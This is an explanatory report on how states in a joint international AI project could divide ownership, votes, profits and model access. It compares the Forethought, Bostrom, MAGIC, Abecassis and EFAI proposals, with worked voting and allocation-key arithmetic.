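# Ownership shares and governing seats for states in a joint international AI project

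## What a state would give up and what a share could give it

In a joint international AI project, several states together own or govern the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Under proposals for such a project, a state would contribute money, equipment or staff, or promise not to build the most advanced systems on its own, and receive a share in return. The share can carry votes, a seat on the board, a claim on profits, access to the finished systems, or some mixture of these. How much of each a state should want depends on what it gives up by joining.

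Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train such a system by using many specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the system does well at many kinds of task. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training costs the same however many countries use the result, while the cost of running the model rises with use. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) base much of their case for a partnership of mid-sized states on this difference, since members could split the fixed cost of training and each have the whole model.

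### Why most states cannot build it alone

The same memo projected that from 2025 to 2028 the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to about $20.6 billion. It warned that the method behind these figures is weak. The cluster projection already looks low, because the research organisation Epoch AI, in *The finances of AI*, puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

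A single training run is also a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training runs for released models, and the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Its rival Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. Epoch AI notes that a competitor could reproduce the leaders' results for a fraction of the original cost by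 learning from them what works. A mid-sized state may therefore well manage a respectable model of its own, but it cannot afford to keep level with the leaders year after year.

Computing power is also very unevenly spread. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves some 18 per cent for all other countries together. The American share of new capacity reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of export controls. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres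 together appear to hold less computing power than a single site in Indiana, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large, publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

Counting computing power by owner gives a different picture from counting it by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, but this leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate would make up about a third of China's total. Governments own little computing power anywhere. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), industry's share rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. A state that wants to bring computing power into a joint project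 will therefore mostly have to buy or rent it from a company. Renting is fairly easy because many of these machines serve customers remotely, but the owner or its government can end the lease.

A few states have influence because they supply something that no frontier project can do without, even if they host few AI data centres. For example, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

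### Income, independence and military weight

A state that renounces a frontier AI industry can estimate the revenue it forgoes, which is large and growing, but it can hardly estimate the profit. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, and attributes the loss largely to computing costs. But $10 billion in computing costs cannot alone explain a loss of that size on that revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, attributes an earlier loss of about $80 billion to accounting, because the company had to revalue notes it had issued when its stock rose. He puts cash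 flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

A state can still get the productivity gains from AI by buying it from abroad, but it loses bargaining position. In a memo, Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". Adopting American or Chinese systems exposes a state to data theft, worse terms of trade, and suppliers that withhold their best models or cut off service, while holding back leaves it behind in productivity and science. They are arguing for a partnership, and they present the choice starkly. A state could also run freely downloadable models on domestic machines. That lowers the risk of a cut-off, though by the memo's own comparison such models trail the leading closed ones by more than six months.

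The middle course is weaker for military uses. Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier states to gain capabilities, such as AI-enabled cyber operations, that conventional defences can no longer stop. They note that the licence for Meta's downloadable Llama models forbids most military uses, and they expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. A defence ministry that relies on someone else's model has to assume that it could lose permission to use it.

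How much of this a state gives up by signing depends on whether it could otherwise have built anything. The United States would give up actual programmes. Italy would give up far less by making the same pledge, because it could probably exercise its option to build only with partners. The designers of any scheme that compensates states for abstaining have to decide whether to compensate them equally for the pledge or according to how much each gives up.

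### Four rights that a share can carry

Profit rights entitle the holder to part of what the venture distributes. Control rights are votes, vetoes and board seats. Use rights let the holder run the venture's models or use its computing capacity or intellectual property. Information rights cover things like accounts, safety test results and advance notice of large decisions. Ordinary company stock usually carries profit rights and votes in proportion to the shares held, and seldom any use rights, but states don't have to combine the rights this way.

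In a hypothetical venture of four states, Norland hosts the data centres and pays the largest part of the cost. Estia pays most of the rest. Varra has shut down its national AI programme. Solmar makes a machine that is essential for producing advanced chips, and has agreed to keep supplying it.

| | Norland | Estia | Varra | Solmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | 50% | 40% | 10% | none |
| Votes (of 100) | 45 | 35 | none | 20 |
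| Veto | none | none | none | over release of the model weights |
| Use of models | full, including the weights | by remote access | by remote access | none |
| Information | full | full | yearly accounts | advance notice of training runs |

Varra is entitled to a tenth of the profits but has no say in whether the venture makes any. The voting members could reinvest every dollar, or they could sell the models to their own ministries and firms at cost. If they sold at cost, the venture would report no profit, but Norland and Estia would still benefit fully through their use rights. Solmar has no claim on the profits, but it can stop the weights from leaving the building. Which state has the better bargain depends on what each fears. Solmar is protected only against a reckless release, so it will still have to pay for any AI it uses.

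Anthropic has split these rights in practice. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that it created a special class of stock, Class T, for a trust with five trustees, and designed the arrangement to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, at first one of five and eventually a majority. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 the trust's position was weaker. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders hold lasting control through a Class F share and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. The value of a small state's stock and board seat would likewise depend on the rights attached to everyone else's stock.

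### How votes and percentages work

In weighted voting, members cast different numbers of votes, but a member with more votes does not always have more influence. Norland has 45 votes, Estia 35 and Solmar 20. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which is more than 50 votes. Any two of the three states can reach that, since even the smallest pair, Estia and Solmar, has 55. Solmar's 20 votes are therefore as useful as Norland's 45 for these decisions.

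Suppose the charter instead requires a supermajority (a threshold above one half) of two-thirds. A proposal now needs 67 votes. Norland and Estia can still pass it together, but no other pair can. The blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision, is 34, and Norland and Estia each have that many. Solmar's votes no longer change any outcome. At a threshold of 85 per cent, the blocking minority falls to 16 votes, which would give Solmar a veto over every decision under that rule, even if no clause mentions Solmar.

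Dilution is the fall in a member's percentage when new shares go to others. Suppose the whole venture is worth $100 billion and its profit rights are divided into 1,000 shares, of which Varra holds 100. To pay for another data centre, the venture sells 250 new shares to Norland and Estia for $25 billion. Varra's holding drops from 10 per cent to 8 per cent (100 of 1,250), but it is still worth $10 billion because the venture is now worth $125 billion. If the buyers had paid less than full value, Varra's holding would have lost some of its value.

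A member whose share of the votes shrinks has no such consolation. If Norland and Estia receive 40 new votes along with their new shares, Solmar has 20 votes of 140, or 14.3 per cent. The others then have 85.7 per cent, enough to meet the 85 per cent rule without Solmar, so Solmar loses its veto even though nobody amended the rule. With computing budgets growing as fast as Anthropic's, a frontier venture would have to raise money often, and each round could move members across a threshold like this.

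### Shares bought and shares granted as compensation

Norland and Estia bought their shares, while Varra received its share as compensation for stopping. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes both kinds of share for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do). Members would receive profits in proportion to what they invest, and outside states that refrain from frontier training would receive some equity free.

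Company law can easily accommodate a bought share, because the subscriber hands over money or something an appraiser can value. Abstention is harder to accommodate because it has no market price. Varra could base its claim on what its programme had cost, the income the programme might have earned, or the danger it posed to everyone else, and these would give very different sums. The last basis would also reward states for starting alarming programmes in order to sell their closure.

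Norland's contribution is complete once its money arrives, but Varra's lasts only as long as it refrains from building, so Varra could collect five years of dividends and start building in the sixth. A company can cancel the shares of an investor who fails to pay, and it can confirm the missed payment from its bank records. To apply a similar rule to Varra, somebody would have to establish what it was running in its data centres. Forethought's draft treaty sets a limit for this purpose. A state needs the project's permission to use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in training a model, and a state that does so without permission loses its good standing and the benefits that go with it.

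A right to sell the share would also cause trouble. If Varra could sell its share to an investment fund, it could keep the cash and restart its programme without losing anything. A compensatory share therefore probably has to be non-transferable, which makes it worth less to Varra than the same percentage would be to Estia. The usual remedy for dilution, a right to buy new shares in proportion to the old, helps only a holder with money to spend. A state that received its share in return for abstaining may need a percentage that new issues cannot reduce, and the paying members would then have to cover its part of every later funding round.

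As of December 2026, no joint project with compensatory shares exists. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues knew of no direct precedent even for several states developing frontier AI together. Judgements about such shares rest on analogies with older multinational ventures, arithmetic like that above, and the wording of proposals.

### Three legal forms

States could place a joint project in a treaty organisation, as they did with the International Monetary Fund and the fusion project ITER. Governments negotiate and ratify a treaty that creates a separate legal body. The treaty can contain any combination of rights the parties agree on, along with a promise not to build elsewhere, which makes it the natural choice for a compensatory share. Treaties are slow to conclude and usually slow to amend. Forethought's draft proposes an intergovernmental organisation of this kind, which would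 hire one or more companies to do the development.

A company owned by states has shares, directors and dividends like any other. It can borrow, hire and sign contracts quickly. But it must be formed under some country's law, and unless a treaty provides otherwise, that country's parliament can change the law and its courts will interpret it. If that country is Norland, it has a power that the table of votes doesn't show. The company's charter is also poorly suited to binding its owners, so a promise by Varra not to train frontier models would need a separate agreement between governments.

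The third form is a private company open to state investors. A government, or a fund it controls, buys stock on the same terms as other buyers. This form needs the least diplomacy and gives the state the least influence. Anthropic's planned share sale indicates the likely terms. Its filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A state that bought that class would have a claim on future profits, while the founders kept control. A state could expect a compensatory share, for which it paid nothing, only if the existing owners agreed to give up part of their own holdings.

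## Ownership and voting terms in published plans for a joint AI project

Most plans for a joint project describe who should take part but give no percentages. Forethought's January 2026 note is more specific, and includes a plain-English draft of the founding treaty. It calls the proposed organisation "Intelsat for AGI", after the multinational satellite venture of the 1960s. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The clauses therefore deserve more attention than the exact figures, which a later drafter could easily change while copying the rest.

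### Who holds what in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because nobody can make advanced chips without them. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which is also essential to making advanced chips, to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members later. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

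The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. States in good standing would receive a further 10 per cent free of charge, half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. A state could lose its good standing by attacking members or by carrying out unapproved training. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to later members, companies and individuals. Any country that had supplied more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. Companies, and states whose only equity came free, would have no representative.

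Free equity raises no money, so the holders of the other 90 per cent have to supply all the capital. If every percentage point costs the same, the United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, pays 52/90 of the capital, or about 58 per cent. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. To raise that much, the United States would pay roughly $578 billion, the other eight founders $167 billion together (about $21 billion each on average), and the buyers of the last 23 per cent about $256 billion.

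Each country's free share would be small. If 185 countries qualified, each would get 0.027 per cent from the half divided equally, and India would get nearly 1 per cent more from the half divided by population. Of every $100 billion in distributed profits, India would receive about $1 billion and Luxembourg about $27 million. For India, that is a small reward for giving up a frontier industry. The plan also offers cheap but restricted access to models over the internet, and it bars states that are not in good standing from all AI-related trade. The threat of losing that trade probably gives a large state more reason to comply than the dividend would.

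The draft treaty gives paying members profits on their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. Their other benefits are the same as those of non-members in good standing, so as the text stands, a founder that pays $21 billion has no better claim to use the finished models than a state that pays nothing.

### Who can reach two-thirds

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, and states vote in proportion to their equity, so the United States could make these decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of votes. Under the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that does the work, deploying a model, releasing its weights, limiting the goals it is trained to follow, determining whether a state is in good standing, and amending the treaty. The list omits dividends and the price of new equity. Unless the drafters add them, the United States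 could decide alone whether the project ever pays out a profit, leaving every other shareholder in Varra's position.

Companies and individuals may buy equity but may not vote with it. It is unclear whether the free 10 per cent of equity carries votes. The main text suggests that it does, because states hold it and the text ties votes to equity, denying them only to holders that are not countries. But the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and not for outsiders in good standing. The American position depends heavily on whether the free 10 per cent carries votes and on who buys the 23 per cent.

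| Who buys the 23 per cent | Does the free 10 per cent vote? | Equity that votes | US share of votes | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| States | No | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies and individuals | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies and individuals | No | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

If all the equity votes, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, a third of a point more than they need. The eight smaller founders hold just under 1.9 per cent each on average. If one of average size refuses, the others drop to about 65 per cent and need votes from the later members and the states in good standing. Even together, those states have only 33 per cent, a third of a point too little to block anything the founders agree on. The United States would have to bargain over every major decision, and its partners would have leverage.

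If companies buy the whole 23 per cent, that bargaining power disappears. Only 77 per cent of the equity then carries votes, so the United States' 52 per cent stake gives it 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to pass major decisions alone without acquiring more shares. It reaches the required two-thirds once 22 per cent of the equity carries no vote. If the free 10 per cent also carries no vote, companies and individuals need to buy only 12 per cent to produce the same result. The draft treaty invites companies with a market value above $1 trillion to join, and most companies of that size are American. If these companies bought in, more of the profits would go to American investors, and the American government's share of the votes would rise because the companies' equity does not vote.

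The United States might start with two-thirds of the votes by itself, because the project sells 23 per cent of the equity in stages and unsold equity normally carries no votes. If the 10 points of free equity carry votes, 77 points would carry votes on the first day and the United States would hold 67.5 per cent of them. It would lose its two-thirds once states had bought more than 1 point. If the free equity carries no votes, the United States would start with 77.6 per cent of 67 points, and states would have to buy more than 11 points before it lost its two-thirds.

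The main text of the note guards against all this by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. However many votes the United States held, it would need five other founders, and any four could stop it. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this requirement, so an American government with 67.5 per cent of the votes could release the weights, remove a state from good standing, or rewrite the treaty.

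The omission looks like an oversight, because Forethought describes the double requirement as the meaningful constraint on American power over the most important decisions. Copying the requirement into the treaty would close the gap. Drafters could also measure the two-thirds against all equity, voting or not, so that the United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points from other holders. The drawback is that if only the founders' equity carried votes, a major decision would need 66.7 of the 67 available votes, so almost any founder could block it.

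Other parts of the plan, such as shutdown switches held by all the founders, do not depend on votes. The percentages may also be temporary, because the draft treaty is an interim arrangement that the parties must replace within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The treaty does not settle what happens to the shares then, so a state that bought in would not know how long its holding would last.

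### What the MAGIC proposal left open

An earlier plan, proposed in 2023 by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went further than Forethought's. Their Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its members would support it collectively and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Because signatories would give up building advanced AI on their own, the division of the proceeds matters more, but the only term given in the abstract is that they would share the benefits equitably.

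That word is compatible with very different allocation keys (rules that turn facts about states into shares). India and Luxembourg would receive the same amount if every state had an equal share, but India would receive some 2,000 times as much if shares were set by population. The abstract doesn't specify a key or a voting rule, so a government could not work out from it what it would get for signing. It also explicitly sets aside the political feasibility of the moratorium and the rules for enforcing it.

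### A company that foreign states can buy into

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers ordinary company law to a new institution. One or more companies would develop AGI under the laws of their home country, and investors worldwide could buy their stock. His fullest example is a single listed American company, AGI Corp. Private investors, charities and state-owned investment funds would hold its shares. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country.

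Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp might have three classes of stock, all with a right to profits, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He gives these numbers only as an illustration. Anyone could buy Class A. The company could restrict Classes B and C to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and it could allot Class C to key parties as founder shares. If the company issued 1,000,000 Class A shares, 50,000 Class B shares and 1,000 Class C shares, all earning the same dividend, the classes would have 1,000,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 votes respectively. Class C holders would have 40 per cent of the votes and receive less than 0.1 per cent of the profits.

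A foreign state that bought 20 per cent of this company in Class A stock would own 210,200 shares. It would receive a fifth of the profits and cast 8.4 per cent of the votes. The effect of the cap therefore depends on whether it limits shares or votes. A limit on shares would let one country buy every Class C share while staying well below 20 per cent. A limit on votes would prevent this, but the company would still have to find out which country's citizens had invested through each investment fund.

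In Bostrom's model, the American government could control AGI Corp without owning any shares. It could forbid the company to deploy a product, or halt the development of more advanced models until the company met certain safety and security standards. In exchange, Bostrom proposes that the government promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreign shareholders to sell. Most of the government's power would come from jurisdiction, which foreign shareholders' votes cannot affect. Forethought's plan instead gives the United States its power through a majority of votes, so partners can at least negotiate over the voting thresholds.

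Other governments would have some ways to pressure AGI Corp outside the shareholders' meeting. They could regulate its products in their own markets. If it were a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a legally defined public mission, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their own territory, which is one of Bostrom's reasons for spreading them across several countries.

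Bostrom's case for this model rests largely on its use of existing institutions and norms. Courts, investors and governments have long experience of protecting property rights, and he thinks these habits may hold up better under strain than a new institution would. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose expropriation. And the model is close enough to current arrangements that governments could adopt it quickly.

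Bostrom's plan resembles current arrangements, which is also a weakness. He wants votes as well as profits to be spread widely, but the founders of today's AI companies have no obligation to sell their votes, and Anthropic's founders are keeping control in its planned share sale. A state that wanted Class C shares would have to persuade a holder to give them up.

A state that stops building would receive no free shares in AGI Corp. Accepting the framework for responsible AI might entitle Varra's citizens to buy stock with more votes, but they would still have to pay for it. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but replies that they would probably have even less over a purely American government project or a privately held American company. That is likely true, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to shut down its programme. The model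 gives such a government a reason to invest in the leader, but it could do so while continuing to build.

### A partnership without the United States and China

The November 2025 blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is intended for mid-sized states with substantial AI talent and computing capacity. It leaves out both leading powers, so no member would start with a majority. Members would contribute in measured proportions, an idea borrowed from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They could contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff, and their licensing rights and access to models would grow with their contributions. The blueprint also allows for an arrangement in which all members share the licensing rights.

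Membership in the partnership would have very little in common with owning stock. The partnership would not have to pursue short-term profit, and its members would benefit mainly through their own firms' cheap and guaranteed access to the models. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for the members, release them openly, or combine these methods. The memo assumes licensing as an illustration. It does not specify how votes would be distributed. It calls for quick decisions, with oversight by the member states and operational freedom for the appointed managers, and warns against the lengthy search for consensus that has slowed some earlier multinational ventures.

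Access in proportion to contribution fits poorly with the memo's argument about fixed training costs, because the partnership saves nothing by withholding a finished model from a small contributor. Running the model costs money for each user, so members could all have the same model and divide the computing capacity for running it according to what they paid. Giving small contributors an older or weaker model would recreate within the partnership the dependency that the memo wants members to escape. If the partnership released the model openly, access would no longer depend on contribution, since outsiders would receive as much as the largest contributor.

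Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets, because a patent would reveal how their methods work. They want any agreement to protect what members bring to the project and to cover secrets that members develop together. Even if a treaty declares that the member states jointly own a training method, researchers will still remember it when they go home, so every member that sends staff will in practice acquire much of the know-how, whatever its ownership share.

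### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) together with the European Commission. The French president's office published the terms in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI is to be a non-profit, open-science AI laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. The first phase is to provide more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and the German technology company Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating states plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, also for five years. A GPU hour is one hour's work by one of the chips that do most AI computing.

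A hundred million chip-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously, slightly less than half the 24,000 in Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter. The private pledge comes to €160 million a year, an amount Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure about every two days in the third quarter of 2026. EFAI is therefore much smaller in scale than the leading companies. The Élysée presents it as a search for breakthroughs beyond large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Such research may well need less computing power at first.

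The founders plan to set up EFAI as a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the European Union created in December 2022 for digital projects involving at least three member states. An EDIC has its own legal personality and can own property, including intellectual property. Its highest body is an assembly of members, which adopts the budget and appoints the director. An EU state must contribute to become a voting member, but the contribution need not be money, so Germany or Finland could qualify by providing computing hours. States that contribute nothing may attend as observers without a vote. Other EU states have the right to join later on fair and reasonable terms.

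Companies and some non-EU countries may also become members if the consortium's statutes allow it. The member states must jointly keep a majority of the votes, however much the other members pay. This reverses Forethought's principle that votes follow equity, and it matters for EFAI because private partners have pledged most of the first billion. However, a joint majority may not protect the states if they disagree. If the seven states split 51 votes equally and companies held the other 49, each state would have a little over 7 votes, and the companies would need only one state's support for a simple majority. The statutes could prevent this by giving companies far fewer votes or none, or by requiring a separate majority of states.

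The Commission takes part in the assembly without a vote. If a centrally managed EU programme contributes money, the Commission can veto decisions, but only those about the activities that programme finances. It has more influence over the statutes, because an EDIC can be set up only by a Commission decision, and the Commission can object to later amendments within 60 days. It has promised to fast-track approval of EFAI.

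The statutes determine how the seven states divide the votes. European Union law requires every EDIC's statutes to set out members' voting rights and, where relevant, rules on the ownership of infrastructure, intellectual property and profits. It doesn't prescribe either one vote per state or votes in proportion to contributions, so Luxembourg could have as many votes as Germany or a small fraction of them. Each member's liability for the consortium's debts is limited to its own contribution unless the statutes provide otherwise.

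Profit-sharing may be the hardest term to settle. The project seems to have begun as a plan of France, Germany and the European Commission called the European Frontier AI Initiative (EFAI). A non-profit laboratory pays no dividends, but EFAI is supposed to produce start-ups, which can become very valuable. Under the plan in *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the project would hand over the companies it had nurtured once private capital could support them. If the consortium keeps no stake in these companies, taxpayers carry the early risk and private investors take most of the later gain. If it keeps a stake, the seven states will need a rule for dividing the proceeds, and they may also quarrel over where each company is based. CFG listed intellectual property among the practical problems a shared project would have to manage.

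Open science limits the value of exclusive rights because anyone can read a published result, including the governments of states that pay nothing. Members' advantage over non-members would then come from the people who work at the laboratory, the firms they later found, and some influence over the research programme. EFAI does not require members to give up their own AI industries in return. The Élysée wants Europe to keep supporting its existing AI companies alongside EFAI, so no member could claim compensation for a forgone industry.

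The timetable lends some support to Bostrom's worry that intergovernmental projects move slowly. CFG expected the launch in the first quarter of 2026, but funding, location and leadership were still undecided that February, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026). EFAI launched in December. It is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. By then it will need a director as well as statutes. It already has an advisory committee, which includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

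A single government can move faster. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, the German innovation agency SPRIND announced a contest for new European frontier laboratories in December 2025 and planned to have the first ten teams working by July 2026. It set aside €125 million over 24 months to build up to three laboratories. Because the programme is national, SPRIND did not have to agree on votes or shares with other governments before starting.

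### The terms compared

The plans differ most in what a state receives for giving up frontier development of its own. Only Forethought's attaches a percentage to it.

| Plan | Owners | Votes | Profits | Access to results | Terms for a state that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | US 52%, eight other founders 15%, states in good standing 10%, buyers 23% | By equity, states only; two-thirds for major decisions, plus six of nine founders in the main text | By investment, with a part for states in good standing | Restricted paid access over the internet | Part of the free 10%, and continued AI trade |
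| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Investors worldwide, perhaps at most 20% for any foreign country | 1, 10 or 1,000 per share, depending on class | By shares held | As a customer | No free shares; may qualify to buy stock with more votes |
| MAGIC (2023) | Collective support by signatory states | No rule in the abstract | "Equitable" benefits, no formula in the abstract | No rule in the abstract | All signatories abstain and share the benefits |
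| Multinational partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Member states, without the US and China | Left to the founders | Secondary to access | Scaled to contribution, or equal | None |
| European Future AI Initiative (Élysée) | Planned EU consortium of seven founding states, open to others | States jointly hold a majority; the statutes divide the votes | Non-profit; the statutes must settle any proceeds | Open science; the statutes settle intellectual property | None; members keep supporting their own companies |

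## Rules for dividing ownership and the fairness case for each

Governments that found a joint project can haggle over each percentage, or they can agree on an allocation key and let the statistics settle the shares. There are five main keys:

- Equal: each of n member states receives 1/n.
- Population: each state receives its part of the members' combined population.
- GDP: each state receives its part of the members' combined gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year. Statisticians can convert national figures at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries.
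- Contribution: each state receives its part of everything the members put in, including the agreed value of equipment and staff.
- Forgone capability: each state receives its part of the members' combined ability to build frontier AI alone. The measure could be computing power or a record of trained models, taken at a cut-off date.

Negotiators can also mix the keys. They give each key a weight, and the five weights add up to 1. A state's share is then

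share = w₁ × equal + w₂ × population + w₃ × GDP + w₄ × contribution + w₅ × forgone capability

where each word stands for the state's percentage under that key. The percentages under every key add up to 100, so the blended shares do too. The free tenth of the equity in Forethought's plan is a small blend of the equal and population keys. The IMF's formula for its members' quotas also mixes several measures.

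### A venture of six members

Suppose that the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan and Nigeria are the only members of a venture. By World Bank figures for 2025, their combined GDP at market exchange rates is $80.2 trillion, or 68 per cent of the $118.35 trillion world total in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026). Population and PPP figures come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which gives each economy's percentage of the world total in 2025. It lists the euro area but not the EU, so the EU figures below add estimates for the six EU countries that don't use the euro.

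No official data exist for the other two keys. For contribution, the example assumes a first call for $100 billion, to which the United States pays $50 billion, China $20 billion, the EU $18 billion, Japan $8 billion, India $4 billion and Nigeria nothing. For forgone capability, it uses Epoch AI's figures for the US and Chinese shares of world AI computing power (72 per cent and about 10 per cent). It assumes 5 per cent for the EU, 2 per cent for Japan, 1 per cent for India and none for Nigeria. The last column gives each key a weight of 20 per cent and measures GDP at market rates.

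| Share in % | Equal | Population | GDP (market) | GDP (PPP) | Contribution (assumed) | Forgone capability (partly assumed) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7 | 8.6 | 38.4 | 24.1 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 38.7 |
| China | 16.7 | 34.9 | 24.3 | 32.3 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 21.4 |
| European Union | 16.7 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 22.9 | 18.0 | 5.6 | 15.6 |
| India | 16.7 | 36.3 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 12.6 |
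| Japan | 16.7 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Nigeria | 16.7 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 |

The American share in this table ranges from 8.6 to 80 per cent, depending on the key. The United States does best under forgone capability, China and India under population, the EU under GDP at market rates, and Japan and Nigeria under equal shares. Each government will probably argue that the key that gives it the largest share is fair, which is one reason to look at the arguments separately from the governments making them.

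The next table gives one key a weight of 60 per cent and each of the others 10 per cent.

| Share in % | 60% equal | 60% population | 60% GDP (market) | 60% contribution | 60% forgone capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.7 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 59.4 |
| China | 19.0 | 28.2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 16.3 |
| European Union | 16.1 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 10.6 |
| India | 14.6 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
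| Japan | 11.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Nigeria | 10.6 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A negotiator can work out the effect of any change without recalculating the table. If the members move 10 points of weight from one key to another, a state gains or loses a tenth of the difference between its shares under the two keys. Moving 10 points from forgone capability to population lowers the United States' share by 7.1 percentage points and raises India's by 3.5. Japan's share rises by less than 0.1 points, so it has almost no stake in this change and could trade its support to either side.

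### Equal claims of states and of persons

The case for equal shares rests on sovereign equality, the principle that gives every member of the UN General Assembly one vote. Small states joining the project would give up the same freedom to build AI as large ones. Small states also have the least power to protect themselves if the project later treats them badly.

The equal key depends heavily on who counts as a state. If the EU joins as one member, it has 16.7 per cent of the six-member venture. If its 27 countries join separately, there are 32 members with 3.1 per cent each, and the EU countries together hold 84 per cent with the same people, money and computers.

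Giving each state an equal share also makes shares per person very unequal. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, object that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The objection still holds, but the count is too high, because the ratio reaches 100 only for countries with fewer than about 3.4 million people, and only about 60 UN members are that small.

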